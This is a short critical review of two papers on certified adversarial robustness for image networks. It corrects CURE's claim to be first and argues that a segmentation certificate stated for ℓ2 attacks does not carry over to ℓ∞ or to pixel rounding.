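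Two of the paper's broader claims need correcting. It calls CURE the first deterministic framework for certified robustness in several norms, but Croce and Hein certified networks in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ in 2019, though at smaller ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii on CIFAR-10. It also presents the rotation and patch results as confirmation that ℓp robustness is the foundation for other kinds, but the small gains on MNIST rotations and the uneven patch results on CIFAR-10 only partly support this. The limitations section is more careful and disclaims universal certified robustness.

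*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* gives robustness formulas for networks that label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian. The formulas hold for any ℓp norm. To find how many pixel labels an attacker with budget ε can change, they sort the pixels by certified radius and count how many radii, starting from the smallest, have p-th powers that sum to at most ε^p. But computing the radii requires a Lipschitz constant in the same norm, and the paper's networks control theirs only in ℓ2.

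The paper's general formula should not be read as a general guarantee, because the abstract specifies ℓ2 attacks. "Flexible" refers to the choice of performance measure, such as the share of correct pixels or the rate of missed polyps in endoscopy images. The paper uses attacks only to check how tight the certificates are.

That mistake would be large. On street scenes of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the network keeps at least 81.80% of pixels correct at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. These images have about 3.1 million values, so converting the radius to ℓ∞ means dividing it by √d, about 1,774, which gives 0.014 of a grey level. Rounding can change every value by up to half a grey level, for a total ℓ2 change of about 3.5, or 35 times the certified radius.
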